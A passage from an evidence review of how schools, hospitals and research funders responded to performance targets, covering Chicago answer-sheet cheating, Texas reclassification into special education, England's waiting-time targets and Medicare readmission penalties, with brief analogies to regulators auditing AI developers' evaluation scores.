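The trials with teachers and auditors lasted only a few years and involved small sums. American public schools have faced rewards and penalties for their test results since the 1990s, and researchers have compared those results with pupils' scores on other tests and their later earnings. Some of the gains were real, but others came from coaching, from leaving weak pupils out of the count and, in a few per cent of classrooms, from altered answer sheets.

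### How No Child Left Behind worked

Five US states had some form of school accountability in 1994 and 36 did by 2000, according to *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, extended the practice to the whole country. Its model was a system Texas had adopted in 1993.

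*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) describes the law's rules. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once in high school. Each state set its own standard of proficiency. Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards having every pupil proficient by 2013–14, both overall and within key groups, such as poor pupils. Schools that received federal aid for poor pupils faced increasingly severe penalties if they kept missing their targets. Their pupils could move to other schools, and the state could replace their staff or restructure them.

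The law set one pass mark for pupils and another for schools. A pupil who improved greatly but stayed below the proficiency mark added nothing to the school's pass rate.

### Pupils near the pass mark and pupils left out

Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100 and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's mark by ten points. Helping a pupil on 55 raises the pass rate, while helping a pupil on 30 or 85 does not.

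Some schools seem to have followed this logic. In a Chicago study cited by Dee and Jacob, Neal and Schanzenbach found that pupils near the proficiency mark improved after the law took effect, while those at the bottom did no better or got worse. In Washington state, Krieg found that both the weakest and the strongest pupils did worse when their school was at risk of penalties. But Ballou and Springer, who studied seven states over four years, found that the law generally raised scores on a low-stakes test, particularly among weaker pupils. A pass mark evidently doesn't always lead schools to neglect the pupils furthest below it.

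C-SAIL, a US education research centre, proposes replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many steps as possible, and giving pupils' progress more weight than their level. Raising a pupil's score from 30 to 40 would then count too.

Schools can also raise their pass rate by changing who takes the test. *Rotten Apples*, by Jacob and Levitt, reports that the economist David Figlio found schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods. Other researchers found schools moving more pupils into special education, which in some places kept their marks out of the school's results. Figlio and a colleague, Winicki, also found schools trying to increase pupils' calorie intake on test days.

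### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt looked for outright cheating by teachers and administrators. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in third to seventh grade gave on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. School staff could easily cheat because they "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off for scoring, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

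The method combines two signs of cheating. The first is a large gain that disappears the following year, since pupils keep what they have learned but not what a teacher has filled in for them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2$$

where $g_t$ is the rank of this year's gain and $g_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year. A class in the middle both times gets 0.5. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 1.71.

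The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as fifteen pupils in a weak class all correctly answering the same five hard questions at the end of the test.

Suspicious answer patterns and large temporary gains can each occur without cheating, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they occurred together. The two were only weakly related among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but large temporary gains were much more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating, and estimated that staff had cheated in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the cut-offs.

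The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers simulated a teacher correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4% of cases. They also chose not to count teachers who filled in blank answers at random, a practice that seemed common. The method wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which an excellent teacher had raised half the pupils' scores by six questions.

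In 2002, the city let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's own scale.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
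| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

Classes with unusually large gains tend to lose some of them on a second test even if nobody cheats. But this tendency can't explain the collapse in the suspected classes, because the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs.

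Cheating also increased with the stakes. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Soon afterwards, it began making pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of detected cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1% per subject test. Stronger classes showed no significant change. The threat of replacing staff seems to have been enough, since the city did not replace the staff of any primary school on probation in those years.

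Teachers mostly cheated for pupils somewhat below the national average, who were most likely to lift a school above the probation threshold. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, but the difference may partly reflect the grade, since only third-grade teachers could test their own pupils. Cheating was 65% less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to work with two sets of correct answers.

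Classes suspected of cheating also clustered in the same schools, which suggests that principals or test coordinators were sometimes involved. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of how educators organise cheating, concludes that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders coordinate it. A regulator that looks only for rogue employees at an AI developer could miss cheating coordinated by the developer's leaders.

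### Large gains on familiar tests

In Kentucky, the question was whether honestly marked scores still measured learning. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains on the state's test, KIRIS, in every subject in primary, middle and high schools. But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

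RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Koretz and Barron, then examined how much of the improvement was real. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, by other RAND researchers, examined a similar question about Texas. Deming and colleagues summarise this research as finding that scores on the high-stakes test improved, often dramatically, while scores on a low-stakes test of similar content in a different format improved slightly or not at all. The Hoover Institution's critical history of Kentucky's reforms describes the same pattern, with small gains on national tests in the 1990s and flat scores on the ACT, a college admission test.

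The Texas test was unusually easy to prepare for because the state published the questions after each exam and kept the content largely the same from 1994 to 1999. The pass rate in eighth-grade mathematics rose from about 58% to 91% in six years. Deming and colleagues cite a content analysis by Stotsky, who found that the test also became progressively easier between 1995 and 1998. Pupils who passed the tenth-grade mathematics exam often struggled to pass the state's algebra exam.

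However, gains on a high-stakes test can be partly real. Jacob (2005) found that after Chicago introduced its penalties, its pupils improved faster in mathematics and reading than earlier trends predicted, and faster than pupils in other large cities in the region. But younger pupils made no similar gains on the state's low-stakes test.

### Gains on the national mathematics test

Researchers disagreed about whether No Child Left Behind raised scores on NAEP, the national audit test. *Gauging Growth* (Fuller, Wright and colleagues, 2007) compared fourth-graders' progress before and after 2002 and found that earlier growth in test scores had largely faded, although mathematics scores continued to rise.

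That comparison can't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed. A recession had just occurred, mathematics teachers had new national standards, and Congress had recently funded a large reading programme. Dee and Jacob therefore used states that had similar accountability rules before 2002 as a comparison group, because the law changed less there. They measured how far each group of states departed from its own earlier trend, and attributed the difference between the groups to the law.

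Both findings could be correct. Suppose yearly growth slowed from 4 points to 1 in states with earlier rules, and from 4 points to 3 in the rest. Growth would have slowed everywhere, but the law would still have added 2 points a year where its rules were new.

Dee and Jacob estimate that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Both the weakest and the strongest pupils gained, which would be surprising if schools had helped only those near the pass mark. In eighth-grade mathematics, the gains were smaller and mostly went to low achievers. Dee and Jacob found no consistent evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

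Schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so this is fairly strong evidence of real learning. Its main weakness is the comparison group, the states with earlier rules. If their progress was slowing because they had already made their easiest gains, the method would exaggerate the law's effect. Dee and Jacob checked whether families had changed schools or states had excluded more pupils from NAEP, and found no sign that either had biased the results.

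### Later education and earnings in Texas

Deming and colleagues followed pupils who started high school in Texas between 1995 and 1999 until they were about 25. The state rated each high school mainly by the share of pupils who passed tenth-grade exams, and the rating depended on the lowest pass rate of any group of pupils in any subject. To avoid the bottom rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising to 50% in 2000. A high rating, "Recognized", required 70% at first and later 80%.

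Because these pass marks rose, the same school could be safe one year and at risk the next. The researchers predicted each school's chance of each rating from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier marks. They then compared year groups for whom the school was near a pass mark with those for whom it was not.

The long-term gains at schools at risk of the bottom rating went to pupils who had previously failed an eighth-grade exam, but such pupils ended up worse off at schools close to the high rating. The table shows the estimated effects on these pupils.

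| Outcome | At risk of the bottom rating | Close to the high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | no clear effect |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at about 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly in special education in tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

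These are meaningful changes for a group in which only 10% attended a four-year college and average earnings at 25 were about $14,000. The students who gained also took more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam. Controlling for this extra coursework removes nearly all of the effect on degrees and earnings.

The outcomes probably differed because the easiest way to reach each required pass rate differed. Special education pupils could take the exam, but their marks didn't count towards the school's rate. If 89 of a school's 114 pupils pass, its rate is 78%, and it needs 80% for the high rating. It can get there by moving three failing pupils into special education, so that 89 of 111 pass. A school where 85 of 212 pupils pass would have to move 42 to raise its rate from 40% to 50%. The pupil numbers in these examples match the average year groups at the two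 kinds of school. The larger schools had little choice but to teach many pupils better.

The harm at schools close to the high rating disappeared when the researchers controlled for special education status. This suggests that reclassification caused the harm, although the reclassified pupils may have differed in other ways. The study compares schools under more and less pressure within Texas, so it can't show whether the system as a whole left pupils better off.

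### Colleges paid for each credential

Under performance-based funding, part of a public college's money from its state depends on results, mainly the number of students who complete a degree or certificate. Inside Higher Ed reported that 41 states had adopted such policies by 2020, and that the share of state funding tied to results ranged from 3% in Arkansas to 100% in Ohio. *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* reports that the share was small in most states and that some states put no money into schemes they had written into law.

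Funding colleges by results has had disappointing effects. *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed two decades of research, focusing on studies that could best separate the effect of the funding from other changes. It found no effect or modest positive effects on the intended outcomes, along with several unintended consequences. InformEd States, a research group that summarised the same literature, lists three of these: colleges restricted access, they favoured shorter programmes, and the funding gaps between them widened.

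The move to shorter programmes is the clearest case of gaming. According to Campus Technology's *Performance Funding Has Unintended Consequences* (2018), two-year colleges in several states earned the same reward for a short certificate as for a degree, and certificates increased sharply at the expense of degrees. If a state paid $2,000 for any credential, one college place could earn $2,000 over two years from a degree student, or $8,000 from four students taking six-month certificates in turn. The certificates were usually worth less in the job market. Some states have since adjusted their formulas.

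Colleges can also improve their completion rate by admitting students who are more likely to finish. Favero and Rutherford (2020) cite evidence that Indiana's public colleges became more selective and enrolled fewer minority students under performance funding. In a separate analysis, InformEd States found that four-year universities produced fewer bachelor's degrees for underrepresented minority students after five or six years where a large share of funding depended on results. Tying more funding to results therefore doesn't reliably fix a scheme that has had little effect.

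Later reviews have reached similar conclusions. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding in the US* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2024) examined 36 articles and found that the policy did not improve completion or equity overall, though results were somewhat better at two-year colleges. In *Four Lessons on Using Outcomes-Based Funding to Improve College Completion Rates*, Slaughter and Ortagus agree that funding formulas alone have had little or no effect on how many people earn credentials. They are more hopeful about premiums (extra payments for outcomes a state particularly wants), which can prevent some of the unintended consequences.

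### What separated real gains from inflated ones

No study varied the features of a scheme one at a time, so any explanation relies on comparisons between places that also differed in other ways. The Texas results suggest that distance from the pass mark matters because it determines how much a school can achieve by manipulating the count. The same would be true of AI developers. If a model falls two tasks short of a pass mark on a 500-task evaluation, the developer's easiest option may be to dispute two of the tasks. If it falls 150 short, disputes won't be enough, and the developer has to improve the model or game the evaluation on a much larger scale.

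Unpredictable tests make coaching harder but don't stop every kind of gaming. In Chicago, detected cheating was no more common when the city reused an old version of the test than when it introduced a new one, because a teacher who alters answer sheets doesn't need to know the questions in advance. Preventing this requires controlling who handles and marks the test. Jacob and Levitt argue that safeguards like those for American college admission tests could greatly reduce this cheating at fairly low cost. The problem is harder at public colleges, which decide for themselves whether a student has earned the credential that brings in funding.

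Secure marking would not have protected the Texas pupils whose marks no longer counted towards their school's rating. An audit test has to include the people or tasks that the rewarded score leaves out, and it must not be open to the same manipulation. High-school graduation would have been a poor check in Texas. There is some evidence that graduation rose among low-scoring pupils at schools close to the high rating, because more of them received special education diplomas, which didn't require passing the exam. The harm showed instead in fewer mathematics courses passed and, later, in worse college records and lower earnings.

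The United States still uses a second test, NAEP, to interpret state results. The 2026 Education Scorecard combines NAEP data with state test results for about 35 million pupils, and ranks Kentucky eighth of 38 states for growth in mathematics, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Kentucky ranks among nation’s best for student recovery* (2026). Earnings are a more direct measure of whether schooling helped, but the Texas researchers needed about eleven years of data after pupils entered high school. AI developers replace their models far sooner, so a regulator would need an audit test that produces results while the model is still in use.

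## Evidence from hospitals paid by targets

Hospitals record whether patients die, which is much harder to coach for or reinterpret than an exam mark. Researchers can therefore check whether hospitals that met their targets also kept more patients alive. They have closely studied England's waiting-time targets, which managers could lose their jobs for missing, and the US policy of cutting payments to hospitals whose patients return too soon.

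### Star ratings in England

In 2001 the British government began publishing yearly star ratings for public health care organisations in England. Each rating combined about 50 measures, including a small set of key targets. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror".

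Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but missing the target had few consequences at first, and some services still managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

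Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had been waiting more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. This comparison makes a UK-wide cause of England's shorter waits unlikely, but it can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of other changes England made at the same time.

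### How hospitals and ambulance services met the targets

Health inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls should fall unevenly as response times get longer. Some services instead recorded a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes.

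Ambulance services also had a lot of freedom over what to count. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. Some services allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would have sped up responses for most patients but slowed them for people in rural areas.

To meet a four-hour target in A&E, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Hospitals also had to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77%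 of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misjudge their waits, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

The most serious documented harm occurred when one large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to its incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The true number is probably higher.

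Nobody knows how common gaming was. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three. The government had no systematic way of checking the data, much of which came from the organisations it was rating. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and suggest, as a cynical explanation, that ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look for bad data. They conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic but that nobody could say how much of them was real.

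### Whether the four-hour target saved lives

Better data from later years helped answer that question for A&E. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to English A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week was fined about $300 for every patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment for an A&E patient. A hospital that saw 2,000 patients in a week would pay nothing if 100 of them waited too long, but about $30,300 if 101 did.

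Gruber and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without the four-hour target, because it applied to the whole country at once and no systematic data exist from before it. They instead used the distribution of waiting times. More than 10% of patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the deadline. They fitted a smooth curve to waits shorter than three hours or longer than six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate what the waits in between would have been without the target. They estimate that the target shortened waits in that range by 21 minutes on average, and that patients who would otherwise have waited more than four hours left about an hour earlier.

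They estimated the effect on deaths in a similar way. In an invented example, 60% of the patients who left between three and four hours would have done so anyway and had a 2.5% risk of dying within 30 days. The other 40% would have stayed longer without the target and had a 3.5% risk. If the target had no effect on health, 2.9% of the whole group should have died. If only 2.5% died, the target prevented deaths equal to 0.4% of the group. The actual estimate was the same size, a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, in deaths within 30 days.

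The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, reported in its summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The target also distorted medical decisions. Hospitals admitted about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward, but without a significant increase in procedures or length of stay. Hospitals seem to have made many of these extra admissions to end the wait that counted towards the target. The extra admissions raised the average cost of an affected patient by about 5%.

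Shorter waits are a more likely explanation for the fall in deaths than extra admissions. Deaths fell most for diagnoses where waits fell most, and especially for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where speed matters. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but prevented about as many deaths. A separate observational study of more than five million patients in England, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. In Australia, researchers found that a four-hour rule reduced overcrowding but could not tell whether it reduced deaths, according to Open Forum.

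The English estimate depends on two assumptions that are hard to test fully. The first is that the patients whom staff hurried through were no healthier than those who still waited more than four hours. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the study understate the benefit. The second is that the target did not change the care of patients who had already passed four hours. If staff neglected those patients because they no longer affected the score, more of them would have died and the study would overstate the benefit. The study also measures the deadline's effect only on hospitals that already had the staff and computer systems to meet it, so it can't show what the policy achieved when it began.

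False records can't explain much of the result. If staff had rewritten times, some final digits would appear too often, but fewer than 1% of records looked wrong on that test. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which would be unlikely if they could easily have changed the records. Performance later fell far below the target, and in December 2019 hospitals dealt with only 79.8% of patients in time.

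### How Medicare penalises readmissions

In October 2012 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began penalising hospitals if too many of their patients were readmitted to a hospital within 30 days of going home. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Congress had created it in March 2010, so hospitals had two and a half years to prepare.

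Gupta (2020) gives the formula in the *Online Appendix* to a study of the programme. The share of its Medicare payments that a hospital loses is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k}\max(0,\; r_k - 1)\,b_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the hospital's readmission rate for condition $k$ divided by the average across hospitals, adjusted for how sick its patients are. $b_k$ is what Medicare paid the hospital for treating that condition over three years, and $B$ is what Medicare paid it for all inpatient care in those years. Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare, $10 million of it for heart failure, and its heart failure readmission rate is 10% above average. It loses 0.1 × 10/100 = 1% of its payments, or $1 million a year.

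The penalty for each extra readmission is large. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 heart failure patients and Medicare pays it $10,000 for each. At the average readmission rate of 20%, 200 of them would be readmitted. If 220 are readmitted instead, each of the 20 extra readmissions costs the hospital $50,000.

The penalty starts at the average and rises steadily, so it creates no jump like the pass marks that American schools faced. But a hospital that is better than average gains nothing by improving, and a good result on one condition can't offset a bad result on another. The penalty is also capped, now at 3% of payments, so a hospital at the cap loses no more money if it gets worse. Fewer than 5% of hospitals had reached the cap by 2015.

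Hospitals seem to have responded to these incentives as expected. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that between 2016 and 2019 excess readmissions fell most at hospitals with the most to gain from reducing them, and rose at hospitals with nothing to gain. Chance could explain some of this pattern, since hospitals that have had a few unusually bad years tend to move back towards the average.

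### Risk adjustment and sicker-looking patients

A hospital that treats very ill people will have more readmissions even if its care is excellent. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing the actual rate with the rate that a statistical model predicts from each patient's age, sex and recorded illnesses:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{average rate} \times \frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{predicted rate}}$$

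Suppose the average readmission rate is 20%, and a hospital readmits 22% of its patients when the model predicts 20%, so its adjusted rate is 22%. If the hospital records more of its patients' illnesses, the prediction might rise to 22%, and its adjusted rate would fall to 20%. The hospital in the earlier example would save $1 million a year this way, without treating anyone differently.

Risk adjustment reduces hospitals' incentive to turn away sick patients, but it also gives them a reason to make patients look sicker. Medicare limits this by taking most diagnoses from the year before the admission and ignoring many that appear only during the admission itself. A hospital would therefore have to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before knowing whether the patient would later count towards its score. A regulator that adjusted AI evaluation scores for the difficulty of the tasks would need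 a similar safeguard, such as having someone other than the developer rate the difficulty.

Adjusted scores can also improve when nobody is gaming them. Before 2011, Medicare's electronic claims had room for nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, most hospitals moved to a format with room for 25. Ody, Msall and colleagues found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81% of admissions had nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010, and 70% had eleven or more in January 2011. Patients looked sicker in the claims data, so adjusted readmission rates fell while hospitals were preparing for the penalties.

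When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses throughout, the extra decline in readmissions after Congress created the programme shrank by 48%. They consider the new format a more natural explanation than gaming, because the number of recorded diagnoses rose suddenly when the format changed. A regulator could similarly credit a reward for higher AI test scores that came from new testing software, if both were introduced in the same year.

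### Whether the penalties reduced readmissions

About half of the faster decline remained to be explained. To see whether the programme had caused it, Ody and colleagues looked at conditions and hospitals that the programme didn't cover. Readmissions had fallen there too, sometimes by fewer percentage points, but from lower starting rates. A 5% reduction takes one point off a rate of 20% but only half a point off a rate of 10%. Measured as a percentage of the starting rate, the declines were statistically indistinguishable.

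Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed. They can't tell which, because they compare patients who have targeted conditions with patients who don't. If a hospital improves the way it discharges all its patients, both groups benefit and the comparison hides the effect.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals that faced larger penalties with those that faced smaller ones, and found a more favourable result. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and reduced deaths from heart attacks. Better care accounted for about half of the effect. Gupta also examined whether hospitals had become more selective about which returning patients they readmitted.

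This design can detect improvements that spread to all of a hospital's patients, and a national change in claim forms matters less if it affected every hospital equally. But hospitals expected large penalties because they had high readmission rates, so the problem of different starting points could arise again. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, a 2021 reassessment, argues that most earlier methods often can't support conclusions about cause. It tests for a change in the trend exactly at the average, where the penalty begins. Hospitals just above and just below that point should be very similar, so such a change would be good evidence of an effect.

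### Patients who came back but didn't count

Medicare counts a return as a readmission only if the hospital formally admits the patient. It does not count a visit to the emergency department or an "observation stay", in which doctors monitor the patient in hospital without admitting them. If 20 of every 100 patients return, a hospital can lower its readmission rate from 20% to 15% by keeping five of them under observation instead of admitting them.

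BIDMC's *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) describes a study of all types of return to hospital between 2012 and 2015. Total returns rose while readmissions fell, because hospitals treated more returning patients in emergency departments and observation units. The fall in readmissions is therefore a poor measure of how many patients stayed well. The shift doesn't show that patients received worse care, since some may not have needed admission. UT Southwestern (2020) also found more use of such care in nine years of claims, and called its results reassuring about patients' safety.

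Hospitals can also change which patients are counted. Until October 2015, a hospital could keep some very ill pneumonia patients out of the calculation by recording sepsis as their main diagnosis. Medicare then widened its definition of pneumonia to include certain sepsis cases, as *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019) explains.

### Whether more patients died

The most serious accusation against the programme is that hospitals turned away patients who needed to be readmitted. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared deaths within 30 days of discharge across four periods of two and a half years, two before the programme's announcement and two after it. Among heart failure patients, the death rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first and second periods and by 0.49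 points between the second and third. Among pneumonia patients, it hardly changed before the announcement and then rose by 0.26 points. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, which fits the accusation. Deaths after heart attacks did not increase.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) used similar records in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* and found no evidence of harm. They plotted monthly death rates and checked whether the trend changed when the government announced the programme or began the penalties. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either point. Among heart failure patients, these deaths had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement.

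The two studies' results for heart failure are roughly compatible. Within Khera and colleagues' margin of error, the monthly trend in the death rate could have steepened by up to 0.015 points after the announcement. Over two and a half years, that would raise the average death rate by about 0.23 points, almost exactly the acceleration that Wadhera and colleagues found. For pneumonia, the same calculation gives an increase of at most about 0.03 points, so the results conflict.

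Some of the increase may reflect a change in where people died. Between 2006 and 2014, pneumonia deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate stayed at about 13%. Wadhera and colleagues also found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that does not depend on when a patient goes home. But for heart failure, Khera and colleagues found that the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, before adjusting for patients being sicker.

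Both studies compare the country at different times, so neither can separate the programme's effects from those of other national changes around 2010. Wadhera and colleagues call for further research before anyone blames the policy.

### Surgeons' death rates

Publishing death rates for individual surgeons gives them a reason to avoid risky patients. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. They put the typical death rate at about 2%, so a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year can expect two deaths. One more death would raise the surgeon's rate by half. By chance alone, about one in seven average surgeons would have four or more deaths in a year, at least double the expected number.

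Risk adjustment doesn't remove the incentive to turn away high-risk patients, because a surgeon can see risks that the records omit. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying without surgery and a 20% chance with it, but the risk model predicts only 10% with surgery because the records don't show how frail the patient is. Operating would halve the patient's risk but, on average, worsen the surgeon's score. After a scandal over deaths in children's heart surgery in Bristol, British ministers promised to publish risk-adjusted death rates from 2004. They missed the date because hospitals struggled to collect enough detail about patients.

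### Changing care or changing records

Reducing waits in A&E seems to have helped patients because waiting was dangerous for some of them. Staff who hurried a patient with sepsis to treatment did good even if they were thinking only of the deadline. A readmission, by contrast, can be a sign of poor care or what the patient needs. A hospital can lower its readmission rate by preventing relapses or by not admitting patients who return, and the rate alone doesn't show which. An AI benchmark made of work that people want done is closer to the waiting-time target, while one that only correlates with useful ability is closer to the readmission rate.

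Control of the records also mattered. By 2011, many A&E departments tracked each patient's wait on computer screens that staff could see, and improving the figures mostly meant moving patients. Ambulance services could change a recorded time afterwards, and a change of less than a minute was sometimes enough to meet the target. Even accurate records showed little about care outside the targets. One study cited by Bevan and Hood found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

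Their remedies are to audit the data independently, send inspectors, and keep some details of the monitoring unpredictable. They would still publish the procedures in advance and the full details afterwards. Inspectors on site can learn things that are missing from reports to a ministry. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspection teams rarely leave without a useful tip-off from staff.

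## Evidence from research funding tied to output

Governments that fund research have much the same problem as a government that wants to fund AI developers by score, because the people they fund know far more about the work than they do. A ministry can count a university's papers and citations, but usually only another specialist can tell whether a paper is good. Australia, Italy and China have rewarded counts, while the United Kingdom has experts read a selection of each university's work.

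### Paying Australian universities by the paper

From the mid-1990s, Australia funded universities partly according to how many publications they produced, with little regard for quality. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) found that the country's share of papers in a large international database had risen by 25% in a decade. In a ranking of 11 countries by citation impact, Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler concluded that evaluation and funding by volume had led academics to publish more papers, and that the impact of their work had declined.

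The extra papers went mostly to weaker journals. According to LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, Butler found that between 1995 and 2000 the number of papers doubled in the least prestigious quarter of journals and rose by 50% in the next quarter, but by only 20% in the top half. If a university that published 100 papers in each quarter in 1995 followed this pattern, it would publish 40 more papers in the top half by 2000, but the top half's share of its papers would fall from 50% to 41%. The average quality of a university's papers can therefore fall even when it produces as much good work as before.

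Van den Besselaar and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output based research funding* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of the world's research and the quality of its research both rose after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding.

The disagreement is largely about dates. Australia had already dropped to tenth place by 1993, so a formula from the mid-1990s can't have caused that fall. Butler's own later figures, reported in LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*, show citations keeping pace with publications in the 1990s but not recovering from the decline of the late 1980s. Anyone who blames the formula therefore has to argue that it prevented a recovery, which is much harder to show. The longer series are evidence against that too, but they don't prove that the formula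 improved research, since quality could have risen for other reasons. Both sides agree that Australia published more.

A funder could instead give more credit for papers in better journals, as Norway did. According to one article, this worked better than Australia's plain count of papers, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argued that the article's own evidence contradicted its conclusion.

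### Citations within Italy

Citations may be harder to inflate than publications when other people have to supply them, but Italy also counted researchers' citations of their own work. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) examines what happened after a 2010 reform that required academics to qualify nationally before they could apply for professorships.

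In the sciences, candidates had to clear two of three pass marks, for journal articles, citations and the h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.) The pass marks were originally the medians for professors already at the rank the candidates were seeking. A committee of five then made the final decision. A researcher with ten papers could gain ten citations by citing all of them in their next paper.

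Baccini and colleagues measured "inwardness", the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in that country. This captures both self-citation and "citation clubs", whose members cite each other to raise their scores. They compared Italy with Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the US. The table shows the rise in inwardness in percentage points.

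| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
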